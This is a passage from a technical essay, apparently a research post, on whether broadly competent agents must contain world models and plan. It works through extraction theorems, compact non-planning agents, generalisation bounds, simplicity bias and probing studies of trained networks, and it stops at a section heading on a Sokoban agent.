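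With K = 10, the lotteries have success probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If r = 0.9, a perfect robot prefers to bet on red in nine of the ten cases, which gives an estimate of 0.9. If r = 0.6, it does so in six, which gives 0.6. Nayebi's Theorem 3 states that, with an average regret of δ̄ over these choices,

average squared error ≤ 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

With no regret and ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05. With a single lottery it is at most 0.5, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Even a small regret allows a much larger error, because the bound grows with the square root of δ̄, reaching about 0.29 at δ̄ = 0.04. Actual errors can also be much larger than regret, so the bound is not large merely because the proof is loose. A robot that believes r is 0.7 when it is really 0.6 chooses wrongly only for lotteries between the two, where the wrong choice adds little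 regret. Over many evenly spaced lotteries, its average regret is about 0.0075. For that regret the theorem allows an error of about 0.12, close to the actual 0.1.

This procedure estimates one prediction at a time. Nayebi also shows how to recover a compact set of rules for updating every prediction after each new observation. That result assumes that a finite list of core predictions linearly determines the rest, and that the engineer can question the agent after several chosen histories. Nayebi expects this to be realistic only in restricted settings that can be reset.

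The best policy in a partially observed environment may need infinite memory, so researchers usually settle for finite-memory policies (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024, *Explainable Finite-Memory Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*). In such an environment, an agent with a fixed amount of memory might not come within δ of the best policy on every goal. In that case, a theorem that assumes it does would not apply to it.

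### The lookup table

For any policy that performs well over a fixed number of steps, there is a lookup table that lists the same actions, so a theorem whose only condition is performance can't exclude tables. Altair's limit on description length excludes them because of their size. In the workshop, each tick adds one of two actions and one of three places to the history, so there are 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, possible 20-tick histories. A shorter program with the same behaviour as the table may fit within the limit, and Altair hopes that whatever makes the compression possible is the structure we are looking for.

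Garrabrant replies that it may take an agent to find a good table. This also applies to a program that prints every possible table, because somebody would still have to pick out the good one. The reply may well be right about a table with 3.7 quadrillion rows, but it changes the claim from one about what is inside a system to one about where the system came from. An engineer therefore can't use it to determine whether a particular robot is planning.

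### A short agent that never plans

Cifuentes's random walk suggests a short agent that performs perfectly on the diagnostic goals without planning. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the size Richens and colleagues used in their experiments, has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With N = 50 trials, each probability has 51 diagnostic goals, one for each k from 0 to 50. A raw table that stores one of two openings for every goal takes 51 × 2,000 = 102,000 bits.

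But a perfect agent's opening switches only once as k increases. It is enough to store the switching point for each transition, a number from 0 to 50. This takes log₂ 51, or about 5.7 bits, so the whole list takes about 11,300 bits. The agent is then:

1. Find the transition that the goal is about, and look up its switching point k*.
2. If k is below k*, open with the action that bets on "more than k". Otherwise, open with the other one.
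3. From then on, choose actions at random.

This agent is optimal on all 102,000 diagnostic goals. The extraction procedure divides each switching point by 50 and recovers every transition probability to within 0.02. Yet the agent never predicts where an action will lead or compares two plans, and after its first move it doesn't observe its current state.

A length limit of 50,000 bits would remove the raw table and keep this agent. Compression has turned the table of answers into a list of transition probabilities in units of one fiftieth, which is very like a stored world model. In that respect the filter does what Altair hoped, but compression has not produced a planner.

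Some such information is unavoidable. If every transition probability is a multiple of 1/50, there are about 2⁵⁵ possible distributions over 20 next states. Each environment has 100 such distributions, so there are about 2⁵⁵⁰⁰ possible environments. Nearly all of them need different switching points, so for at least some of them, any program that is optimal on the diagnostic goals must be at least about 5,500 bits long. This bound on program length holds for both planners and non-planners.

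Garrabrant's reply has less force against this agent than against the giant table, because a program could fill in the list without planning, by taking random actions and counting what happens. The resulting switching points would be slightly inaccurate. An engineer still had to think of the procedure, so Garrabrant's broadest version, which includes a program's whole causal history, could still count the engineer as the agent.

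The agent need not do well on any other goals. Suppose we ask the same kind of agent, built for the workshop, to alternate between the Bench and the Dock on ten consecutive ticks, starting at the Bench. The best policy chooses Fast every time and succeeds with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028. Random choices succeed with probability 0.55¹⁰, or 0.0025, a regret of 0.91. The switching-point agent is therefore not a counterexample to the conjecture, which is about systems that perform well in a wide range of circumstances. It shows that the part of the assumption used in Theorem 1's proof doesn't require planning.

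Computing time causes a separate difficulty. The agent above is fast only if it is given the goal in a short form, such as "this transition, k = 18". Written out in full, the goal lists all 2⁵⁰ patterns of 50 trials, which would take 13 days to read at a billion patterns a second. Theorem 1 assumes competence at goals of this size, and no agent with a realistic time limit could meet that assumption if the goals were written out in full. Cifuentes's goals with two alternatives avoid the problem because their length grows only in proportion to the number of trials. A version of the switching-point agent is optimal on those goals too.

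### Environments simpler than their best policies

To show that a short policy has to plan, one could look for an environment with simple rules whose best policy is very complicated. A program that stored the rules and planned with them could then be short, while a program that stored the policy directly would have to be long.

*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) constructs an environment of this kind. Its state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. One action shifts all the digits one place to the left and drops the first. The other does the same and then adds 2⁻ᴴ, which changes digit H of the result. H is the horizon, roughly the number of steps for which future rewards still matter. The agent receives a reward whenever the first digit is 1 and a small penalty whenever it takes the second action.

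Suppose H is 4 and the state's digits begin 0.10110. A plain shift gives 0.0110, and adding 2⁻⁴ turns this into 0.0111. The new 1 will reach the front after three more shifts and earn a reward there. If the fifth digit had already been 1, the plain shift would have been better. The optimal policy is therefore to choose the second action exactly when digit H + 1 is 0.

The graph of each action's effect on the state consists of at most three straight lines. The policy switches between the two actions whenever digit H + 1 changes, which divides the range of states into 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces. Dong and colleagues prove that any policy that earns at least 92% of the best reward also needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. A neural network with a fixed number of layers can produce that many pieces only if it is exponentially wide.

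Planning reduces the number of pieces the agent must store. If it looks k steps ahead using the environment's rules and then consults a stored estimate of future reward, the estimate needs only 2ᴴ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ pieces. A simple planner that tries every sequence of actions takes about 2ᵏ times as long. For H = 10, the exchange looks like this:

| Steps of planning | Pieces in the stored estimate | Running time, relative to no planning |
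|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,048 | 1 |
| 5 | 64 | 32 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 |

Halving the storage doubles the time. An agent with little storage and plenty of time would therefore do better to plan, and in the opposite case it would do better to store the answers.

Dong and colleagues also generated environments at random, with rules of at most four pieces and a horizon of 10. With a completely random method, 8.6% of 1,000 environments had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. With a method designed to make the rules fluctuate more, 68.7% had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces. In one environment whose optimal policy had 765 pieces, a standard learning method without planning failed to get close to the optimal reward, even with a network of 16,384 hidden units and a million training runs. Adding three steps of planning with a learned model brought the reward close to optimal.

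None of this proves that a short policy must plan. In the constructed environment, the best policy reads one binary digit, which a program of a few lines can do. The lower bound applies to networks with a fixed number of layers. Dong and colleagues say that a network with H layers could represent the solution, though they found such networks hard to train. The few-line program could find digit H + 1 by shifting the number left H times and reading the first digit, which amounts to running the environment's rule forward H steps. This simulates one future and compares no alternatives, so whether it counts as planning depends on the definition.

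It is also unclear how often real problems are like this. Dong and colleagues tried several simulated robotics tasks, including controlling a humanoid and turning a cube with a hand, and found none whose best known policy was too complex for a sufficiently large network. They add that the opposite can happen, since an environment may have complicated rules that hardly affect the reward.

Later work extends the comparison to other environments. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) describes a broad class of environments whose rules fit in small constant-depth circuits, while the function that gives the value of each action needs exponentially large ones. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes environments built from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain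 type of logical formula can be true. A network with a constant number of layers can represent these environments' rules but not the optimal policy.

Unlike the environment with binary digits, the 3-SAT environments require an optimal agent to solve a problem with no known fast method, so having the right model doesn't make the agent fast. To prove that an agent with limited time must plan, we would need environments in between, where planning fits within the time limit and no other method does.

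### Policies as finite machines

The small structural theorem in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* does limit how an agent computes. Its agents are finite automata that read the goal and history one symbol at a time, so their memory can't grow with the history, and their computing time grows only in proportion to the length of what they read.

The environment grows in stages, and each stage keeps the old states and goals and adds new ones. A policy's performance at a given stage is the sum of its chances of success over all goals and starting states. The post gives every finite lookup table a default action for cases its rows don't cover. The rows cover only finitely many combinations of goal and starting state, and on all the others the table behaves like a policy that always takes the default action. Its performance at any stage can therefore exceed that of the constant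 policy by at most a fixed amount, however good its rows are.

A policy whose performance grows faster than that of every constant policy therefore isn't a lookup table. At least two of its actions must each be its output on infinitely many inputs. A finite-state machine can do this only by revisiting states as it reads its input.

This deals with lookup tables without limiting description length, which Altair had suggested might be possible. But very simple machines meet the condition. The robot that chooses Fast for hurried errands and Slow for patient ones meets it if the supply of both kinds of errand keeps growing, though it reads only one feature of the goal. Even a single ring of states is enough if some states output Fast and others Slow. The post says that such loops are a long way from agent structure, and it suggests Turing machines and stronger assumptions about the environment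 as next steps.

### The missing theorem

Nobody has proved a theorem showing that agents that perform well under explicit limits on memory and time must be planners. Such a theorem might cover a fixed class of environments and a family of goals, and agents with ℓ bits for their program and stored data, b bits of working memory, and τ steps of computation per action. Regret would be relative to the best policy that fits within the same limits, so that the standard is achievable. The theorem would state that every policy within the limits with regret of at most δ contains a model of its environment with an error of at most ε, and chooses its actions by comparing the model's predictions for different plans. It would have to give ε as a function of ℓ, b, τ and δ.

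The limits must leave enough room for a planner but not for a list of answers. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, that range might begin at about 245 rewards. Harwood and colleagues showed that an optimal policy for one reward takes about 46 bits, so at that point a list of policies becomes longer than the 11,300-bit list of switching points. With fewer rewards, the shortest agent may well be a list of policies. A stored model takes less room once there are more rewards, but the agent also needs a planning program, which raises the threshold somewhat.

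Passing the threshold would still not prove that the agent plans. The 245 policies may share structure that allows a shorter list, and a short program without a planner might use it. A tight time limit τ also works against the conjecture. Looking up an answer takes a few steps, while a standard planning method for this environment goes through all 2,000 transitions many times. If τ is too small for that, only agents that stored their answers in advance can meet the limit.

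*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a quantity, the length of the shortest additional input that lets a system, given what it already stores, reach a required performance within a fixed amount of computation. We could calculate this length for all programs, then for only those that don't plan. If the second length is greater, any successful program shorter than it must plan. Proving that it is greater is hard, because the proof must rule out every short, fast program without a planner. Dong and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues proved lower bounds of this type for shallow networks and circuits, but restricting depth also excludes most planners, since planning takes many sequential steps. No such bound exists yet for general programs with a time limit, and there is no agreed definition of "planner" to use in one.

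## Whether training produces the model

Richens and colleagues conclude from Theorem 1 that training cannot make an agent broadly competent at long tasks unless the agent also learns a world model. The theorem rules out a competent policy that lacks the information in a world model, but it does not show whether a given training method ever reaches a competent policy, or what kind of program the method finds.

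The claim that an agent has learned a model could mean any of the following:

- The policy determines a model, so an outsider can compute the transition probabilities from its choices.
- Training put that information into the policy.
- Training favours programs that represent the model over programs that behave the same way without representing it.

### A list, a copy and a network

If a robot follows a list of switching points from an engineer who has measured the workshop, its policy determines a model without any training.

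The engineer then trains a second robot, which has never been in the workshop, to give the same answers as the list. Training puts the information into this robot, but the information comes from the engineer's measurements. If the engineer had written down a switching point of 18 out of 20 where the right one was 7, the second robot would have learned 18.

The third robot runs on a neural network that starts with random weights and learns by attempting goals in the workshop. Nobody used any knowledge of the workshop to choose the starting weights. If the trained policy later determines the transition probabilities to within 0.05, that information must have arrived during training, since nothing else connected the network to the workshop. For a network like this, "the policy determines a model" therefore implies "training put it there". (A designer who builds facts about the workshop into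 the network's architecture breaks the implication.)

None of this shows whether the network represents the probabilities or stores a long list of answers. Similarly, Zhu (2026) says in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that learning a policy need not involve explicit world modelling, even if good decisions often depend on capturing some of the environment's dynamics.

### What a learning theorem would need

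A proof that a training method produces a world model would have to show that training reaches low regret on the goals it uses, and that this low regret carries over to the diagnostic goals. Extending the result to the program inside the agent would also require showing that training favors some programs over others that fit equally well.

There is no general guarantee for the first step, and the diagnostic goals are hard to train on. Cifuentes showed that goals with two unbroken runs, which are short to write down, are enough to recover a model. But in the earlier example even the best policy achieves one of them only about twice in 10,000 attempts, so a robot that learns from its successes would have little to learn from.

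### From sampled goals to all goals

Standard learning theory supplies most of the second step. Suppose an engineer draws m goals independently at random and uses them to train a policy, which is a program of at most L bits. The question is how much the policy's average regret over all goals can exceed its average regret on the training goals.

For a policy chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives the answer. The average over m random goals falls short of the true average by t or more with probability at most e^(−2mt²). But training chooses the policy after seeing the goals, so it might pick one that was merely lucky on them. To allow for this, we add up the probability of such luck over every policy that training could have chosen. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of at most L bits, so the total is at most 2^(L+1) e^(−2mt²). Setting this equal to a small number η and solving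 for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − η,

average regret on all goals ≤ average regret on training goals + √( ((L + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/η)) / 2m ).

When L is large, the last term is close to √(L ln 2 / 2m). For L = 10⁶ and m = 10⁸, it is about 0.06. A robot that attempted one goal per second would need about three years to attempt 10⁸ goals.

A network with 625 billion weights of 16 bits each has L = 10¹³. To get the same 0.06, the engineer would need about 10¹⁵ goals, which would take about 32 million years at one goal per second.

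Large networks can still do well under a bound of this kind if they are compressible. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives a version in which L is roughly the trained model's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes what the model computes. If the 10¹³-bit network can be compressed to 10⁶ bits without changing its behaviour, 10⁸ goals are enough again. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) builds an account of deep learning on this idea, in which a very flexible family of models is harmless if training favours compressible ones.

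The bound is tighter for a policy with zero regret on every training goal. If its true average regret were δ̄, it would have some regret on each random goal with probability at least δ̄, so it would have zero regret on all m goals with probability at most (1 − δ̄)ᵐ. Summing over all the programs again gives an upper bound on δ̄ of about L ln 2 / m, which is 0.007 in the example with 10⁸ goals.

Nayebi's theorem starts from these limits on average regret. Suppose the engineer draws a transition and a value of k uniformly at random for each training goal, and the policy's training regret is 0.01. Its average regret over all diagnostic goals is then at most 0.07. With N = 10,000 trials per goal, Nayebi's bound on the average model error is about 0.11.

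That is informative in the three-place workshop, where estimating every probability as 0 gives an average error of 1/3. With 20 states, the same guess has an average error of only 0.05, so the engineer would need a much lower regret. Reducing the 0.06 to 0.01 takes about 3.5 billion goals, or 70 million if the policy has a perfect record. But an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has only about 20 million diagnostic goals at N = 10,000, so training on all of them would be easier, and sampling saves work only in much larger environments.

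The bound also assumes that training regret is known, but the engineer sees only successes and failures, and can't calculate regret from them without already knowing the workshop.

### Training on the wrong goals

The bound relates performance on the training goals to performance on other goals drawn in the same way. If the engineer trains the robot only on patient errands, a policy of always choosing Slow has no regret. Its program is so short that a few thousand errands would be enough to show that it does well on nearly all patient errands. But its regret is 1 on every diagnostic goal about Fast at the Dock, however many patient errands the engineer adds, because it never uses Fast and so never completes a trial.

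If only some training goals are diagnostic, the bound weakens in proportion to how rare they are. When one goal in 100 is diagnostic, an overall average regret of 0.005 is compatible with an average of 0.5 on the diagnostic goals. To compensate, the gap in the bound must shrink by a factor of 100, which takes 10,000 times as many goals.

AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that in reinforcement learning the data a system sees shift as its policy improves. The bound holds for any method of choosing the policy, but it doesn't cover goals chosen according to how the policy is doing, as when a trainer moves on to harder goals once the easy ones are solved.

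### Models recovered from trained agents

Theory leaves much open, so experiments on trained systems matter. The agents in the 20-state experiment of Richens and colleagues had a model from the start. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) instead trained "model-free" agents, meaning nothing in their design stores or predicts transitions.

These agents learn Q-values. A Q-value is an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. If the Q-values are consistent, each one equals an average over the possible next states s':

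Q(s, a) = Σ P(s' | s, a) × (reward at s' + γ × value of s'),

where γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. Normally P is fixed and training adjusts Q. Letcher and colleagues hold Q fixed and solve for P.

Each goal gives one such equation for every state and action. In the workshop, a row of the table has three unknown probabilities that sum to one, so two goals with suitable rewards are enough to determine the row. The method needs far fewer goals than the diagnostic method because a Q-value is a precise number, while a choice between Fast and Slow gives only a single bit. But it requires access to the agent's Q-values, whereas Theorem 1 requires only the agent's choices.

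The main experiment used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agents were rewarded for moving the fingertip to one of four positions. Their Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, yet the model recovered from them had an error of only 0.00012. This is probably because the equation depends on how the values of successive states are related, which can be right even when the values themselves are wrong. Policies trained entirely inside the recovered model were close to optimal on three new goals, including reaching a particular joint velocity, although the original agents had been rewarded only for positions.

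Letcher and colleagues then varied the width and depth of the network, with ten runs of each size. Agents that earned more reward had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error.

This is good evidence that ordinary training can put a model into an agent that was not designed to have one, but weaker evidence about how much of the fitted model came from the agent rather than the fitting procedure. Four goals are too few for the guarantees that Letcher and colleagues prove for Reacher's type of reward. They also show that in finite environments, when the Q-values leave part of P undetermined, the procedure fills the gap from its initial guess. The fitted model's bias toward smooth motion may do something similar in Reacher. Still, the same procedure gave worse models for worse agents, and this correlation suggests that the agent supplies a lot of the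 information.

In another of their experiments, they trained two agents in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill. One agent was trained on positions and the other on velocities. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true model. The agents may have learned the same slightly wrong model, or the extraction procedure may have introduced the same error into both.

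### Built-in models that are wrong

Even an agent designed around a world model may not learn an accurate one. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tests three such designs (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) on Reacher and two simple balancing tasks. Each has a component that predicts how the agent's internal description of the world will change after an action. The test runs this component through a recorded series of actions and compares its prediction with the description the agent forms from what actually happened.

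DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which train their models partly on reward, often did well at the task even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. When the agents learned from camera images, the predicted angle of a balanced pole diverged from the true angle within 0.6 seconds. Positions were easy to read from the internal descriptions (errors of 0–7% of a chance baseline in most conditions), but it was harder to read velocities (3–22%), which an agent needs to predict motion.

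Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the missing predictive information may be in the parts of the agent that choose actions and estimate rewards. That would fit the Reacher results of Letcher and colleagues, who looked for the information in the same kind of component, although their agents saw the arm's true state rather than images. A simpler explanation is that each agent had a single task, and an agent with one reward can be optimal without an accurate model.

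### Orbits without Newton

The best-known test of whether training finds the underlying mechanics used a predictor rather than an agent. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. The data came to 20 billion tokens, with each coordinate rounded into one of 7,000 bins. In new solar systems, the network's predictions of the next position accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999).

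Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network extrapolated from a small amount of new data. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should rely on masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They made 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of these quantities, and trained the network a little further on each. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states.

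In another test, they trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all nonsensical, and three of them didn't involve distance. For a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

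The data may explain part of this failure. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network had little chance to learn the mass. That doesn't explain why the distance dropped out.

In a related test on the board game Othello, about 90% of the trained models' top predictions were legal moves. But a transformer trained to predict moves did no better than an untrained one when both were trained further on new functions of the board. The original training barely changed its score for treating identical boards alike (0.70, compared with 0.71 without it) and lowered its score for telling different boards apart from 0.84 to 0.62. When Vafa and colleagues trained other models to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board, which was all the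 original task required.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the orbit failure to the network's design. Positions were rounded into 7,000 bins, and each bin was given an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. A linear fit from the learned codes to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, which is too crude for a law that depends on distance.

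They therefore trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using the coordinates themselves and adding noise to the inputs so that small errors did not build up. What the network represented then depended on how much of the past it could see:

| Positions visible | Fit to the shape of the ellipse (R²) | Fit to the gravitational force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

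Networks given a long series of past positions appeared to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. Those given only two positions appeared to compute the force, as in Newton's mechanics. The ellipse-fitting networks predicted more accurately over long stretches because they were less sensitive to noise.

This matters for any theorem about which models training favors. Selecting for accuracy would have picked the ellipse, and the experimenters got the force only by hiding most of the past from the network. However, these fits show which quantities someone can read from the network, not which ones it uses.

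### Tables of shallow circuits

One argument in online discussions of the agent-structure problem in 2026 was that language models may be capable without being built like agents. A language model produces each token, a word or part of a word, in one pass through a fixed number of layers, about a hundred in a large model. This limits how many computations can run in sequence. On this view, the model is something like an enormous lookup table whose entries are short programs. The programs share weights, and each can use the output of others.

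The evidence for this view is mostly impressions of how the models behave. They seem to try one strategy after another instead of using the details of a failure to plan better, and their misbehaviour looks opportunistic. If the view is right, training has produced competence without a central planner, and it might be possible to make a model safe by checking its circuits one at a time.

A possible reason is that gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts weights to improve performance on individual examples, which might favour many narrow fixes over one general method.

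The argument's proponent partly concedes the most serious objection, which is that language models now write out long chains of reasoning. Each pass through the network can build on the text of earlier ones, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of steps. A pass can also use internal results from earlier positions, which hold far more than the ten or so bits in the latest token. Enough shallow circuits can be combined into any program, so a model made of them may still be planning. Critics also doubted the conclusion about safety, because circuits that behave well in familiar situations may combine badly in new ones.

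*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) turns a similar idea into the prediction that a language model will succeed at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. The rarity of a task should then predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's. For example, slightly changing the rules of chess should hurt a model's play more than a person's. But the theory is hard to refute without a measure of similarity fixed before the test, since someone can always call a task similar once a model has solved it.

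### What simplicity bias selects

Many different networks can fit the same training data, so something besides fit must determine which one training finds. The leading explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency for networks to compute simple functions. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes numerical evidence that networks with random weights are much more likely to compute simple functions of bit strings than complicated ones, but notes that a rigorous proof was still missing.

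Training itself adds a bias towards simple functions. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) summarises experiments in which gradient descent started with roughly linear functions and moved on to more complex ones. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which networks could classify examples by either of two features, one needing a single straight cut and the other several. The networks used the simple feature even when it separated the classes by a smaller margin, so a simplicity bias can hurt. Researchers have also constructed noisy datasets from which transformers fail to learn the right rule because their simplicity bias is so strong.

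Researchers disagree about how much of the bias comes from gradient descent. The volume hypothesis is that networks that generalise well take up most of the space of weights that fit the data, so any search would probably find one. One way to test this is to draw weights at random until a network fits. If random weights compute the target function with probability p, the search takes at most about 1/p draws on average, and log₂(1/p) replaces L in the generalisation bound. A simple function has a large p, so learning it takes few examples.

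Earlier tests of the volume hypothesis gave conflicting results. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the test that found against it used at most 32 training examples, while the one that supported it used far more. They estimated the volumes for image classifiers with binary weights, using three architectures and 30, 300 and 600 training examples. Gradient descent generalised better than random sampling would, but its advantage generally shrank as the number of examples grew. If that continues at larger scales, a theorem about which policies fill most of the weight space could partly replace a theory of training. Nobody has tested this on agents with many goals.

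"Simple" also needs a definition. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that every predictor has a simplicity bias relative to some way of describing functions, so knowing only that a bias exists is uninformative. For example, a planner might be short as a computer program but long as a set of network weights.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, connects the two kinds of length. Trainers often use weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Musat considers transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store each weight to a fixed precision. For a function f whose shortest program has K(f) bits, the smallest total weight that can compute it, suitably scaled, approaches

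K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as K(f) grows. If the formula were accurate at a million bits, such a function would need about 50,000 weights of the smallest non-zero size. The logarithm appears because most of the information is in which weights are non-zero, and giving the position of each one takes about log₂ K(f) bits.

This is the closest theory has come to proving a bias among programs with the same behaviour, because the penalty favours the most compressed network for a given function. But Musat proves this only for the best possible solution to the training problem, which gradient descent may never find.

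The most compressed network also doesn't have to be a planner. As with a limit on description length, the shortest program may be a list of answers when there are few goals, and may use a stored model without comparing plans when there are many. Most of the other simplicity results rank functions rather than programs, so they don't distinguish between a list and a planner, which can compute the same function.

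## Whether the recovered model is a mechanism inside the agent

Suppose two robots give the engineer the same answers about the worn wheel, so the extraction procedure returns 0.35 for both. One robot stores 0.35 in memory and uses it to work out which bet is better. If the engineer overwrites that value with 0.7, the robot switches at k = 14 instead of 7. The other robot has only a list of openings.

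If both robots do equally well on all other goals, Theorem 1 applies to both, but only one of them has a model that it consults. Getting from the theorem to the agent-structure conjecture would take an argument with four steps:

1. The agent's choices carry information about the transition probabilities.
2. Whatever produces the choices therefore carries the same information.
3. The information sits in a part of the agent that we can identify.
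4. The agent uses that part to plan.

Richens and colleagues proved the first step for agents that meet their standard, and the second follows from it with a qualification. The other two steps don't follow. The robot with the list never plans, and other designs scramble the information or spread it out.

### Information without a location

A neural network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Richens and colleagues say that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because the agent's policy is a function of them. This is true of the activations for all possible goals taken together, and of the network's weights, which determine the whole policy and therefore the table that the extraction procedure returns.

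The activations at any one moment need not determine a model of the whole environment, even if the policy does. When the engineer asks about k = 10, the activations only have to determine one opening, which is a single bit. The switching-point agent, for example, looks up only one of its 2,000 numbers. Someone who records a network during one decision may therefore find no model of the whole environment.

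The information can also be present but unreadable. Suppose the engineer encrypts the robot's table and the robot decrypts one entry at a time. The robot's memory and program still determine every probability, but no simple decoder could recover the probabilities from the memory.

Alex Flint describes a more natural difficulty in the comments on Wentworth's 2022 post. Flint's agent starts with some plan, then repeatedly samples a batch of possible world models, scores each model, and improves the plan slightly under each one in proportion to its score. Flint expects it to reach the same plan as an agent that first works out how probable every model is and then plans. But Flint's agent never stores a best model or a distribution over models.

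Suppose the robot has a log of 100 trials of Fast at the Dock, 35 of which ended in the Ditch. To choose its opening for the goal with k = 7, it could draw a random value of P and calculate how likely the log would be if that value were right. It would then multiply this likelihood by the advantage that opening with Fast would have, add the result to a running total, and discard the value. After many draws, it would open with Fast if the total were positive.

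This robot has a log but no table of probabilities. Dividing numbers in the log gives 0.35, and changing the 35 to 70 would change the robot's openings. So the robot arguably has a stored transition predictor, but no boundary between modelling and planning. Flint suspects that one could entangle the two much further, and would be very interested in a proof that the most efficient version has to separate them. Such a proof would be one way to establish the third step.

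Flint also gives a case in which efficiency does produce the separation. In the earlier example of a computer that builds robots and copies the best ones each day, improvement is slow. The computer could speed it up by training a predictor on video from the robots, then searching for designs that the predictor rates highly. It would then have a world model separate from its search process. Flint thinks this may be just one way to organise information for action, and the one engineers happen to have settled on.

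### A model the agent acts as if it believed

The variant of Theorem 1 that recovers an agent's own model replaces the real environment in the competence condition with a transition table M:

Pr_M(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest Pr_M any policy could reach),

where Pr_M is a probability calculated from M. The proof is otherwise unchanged, so the extraction procedure returns M with the same error bound. A robot that wrongly puts the chance of landing in the Ditch at 0.9 now satisfies the condition, and the guarantee covers the 0.9 that the engineer recovers.

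The variant does not show that the agent has a model, and Richens and colleagues say that its condition amounts to assuming one. Read literally, the formula is weaker and requires only that some table M exists under which the robot's choices are nearly optimal. A list that switches at 18 out of 20 meets this requirement with an M of 0.9, although nothing in the robot holds a belief. If we take M to be a stored model, its existence is therefore a premise, and if we take M to be a table that the robot acts as if it believed, nothing follows about whether the robot stores a model.

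The condition is still not trivial, because some policies fail it for every M. Suppose a deterministic robot opens with Fast at k = 3 and with Slow at k = 15. With δ = 0.2, the first choice is acceptable only if P is below about 0.2, and the second only if P is above about 0.75. No value of P satisfies both, and the engineer can detect this without knowing anything about the workshop.

### Reading a board from a network

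Since behaviour cannot settle the last two steps, researchers have looked inside trained networks. The best-known early study is *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Li, Hopkins and colleagues. They trained a small transformer only on sequences of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's. The network learned to predict legal moves without being given the rules or a picture of the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a follow-up by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, reports that the network had eight layers and a hidden state of 512 numbers.

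The experimenters then trained probes, which are small separate programs that predict some fact about the world from a network's activations, here the contents of each square. The original probes were nonlinear, but linear ones also work if the board is described in a suitable way. *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports their accuracy as above 99%. Similar probes fail on a network with random weights, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, so training must have produced the information the probes detect.

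A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can use, but not where the information came from. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists three possible sources: stored relations, a computation done on the spot, and the decoder itself, which may have learned to reconstruct the property. The training text could be a fourth. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, point out that word counts alone contain a rough linear model of geography. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests this possibility by rerunning four published analyses with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, in place of a language model's activations.

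A probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. To test this in Othello, the experimenters changed the network's activations to represent a different board, but left the transcript of moves unchanged. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that the network uses its representation of the board, though later work found that it also relies on a variety of brittle heuristics. The board representation also describes only the current state, without probabilities for what each action would do, and the network was predicting random legal moves, not choosing moves to win.

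Other systems struggle to use a model that can be decoded from their activations. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), language models received random walks over a grid whose squares were named with arbitrary words. Their activations came to reflect the grid's layout, but the models did poorly at a task that required using that layout. They usually did much better when the prompt described the grid explicitly.

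### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

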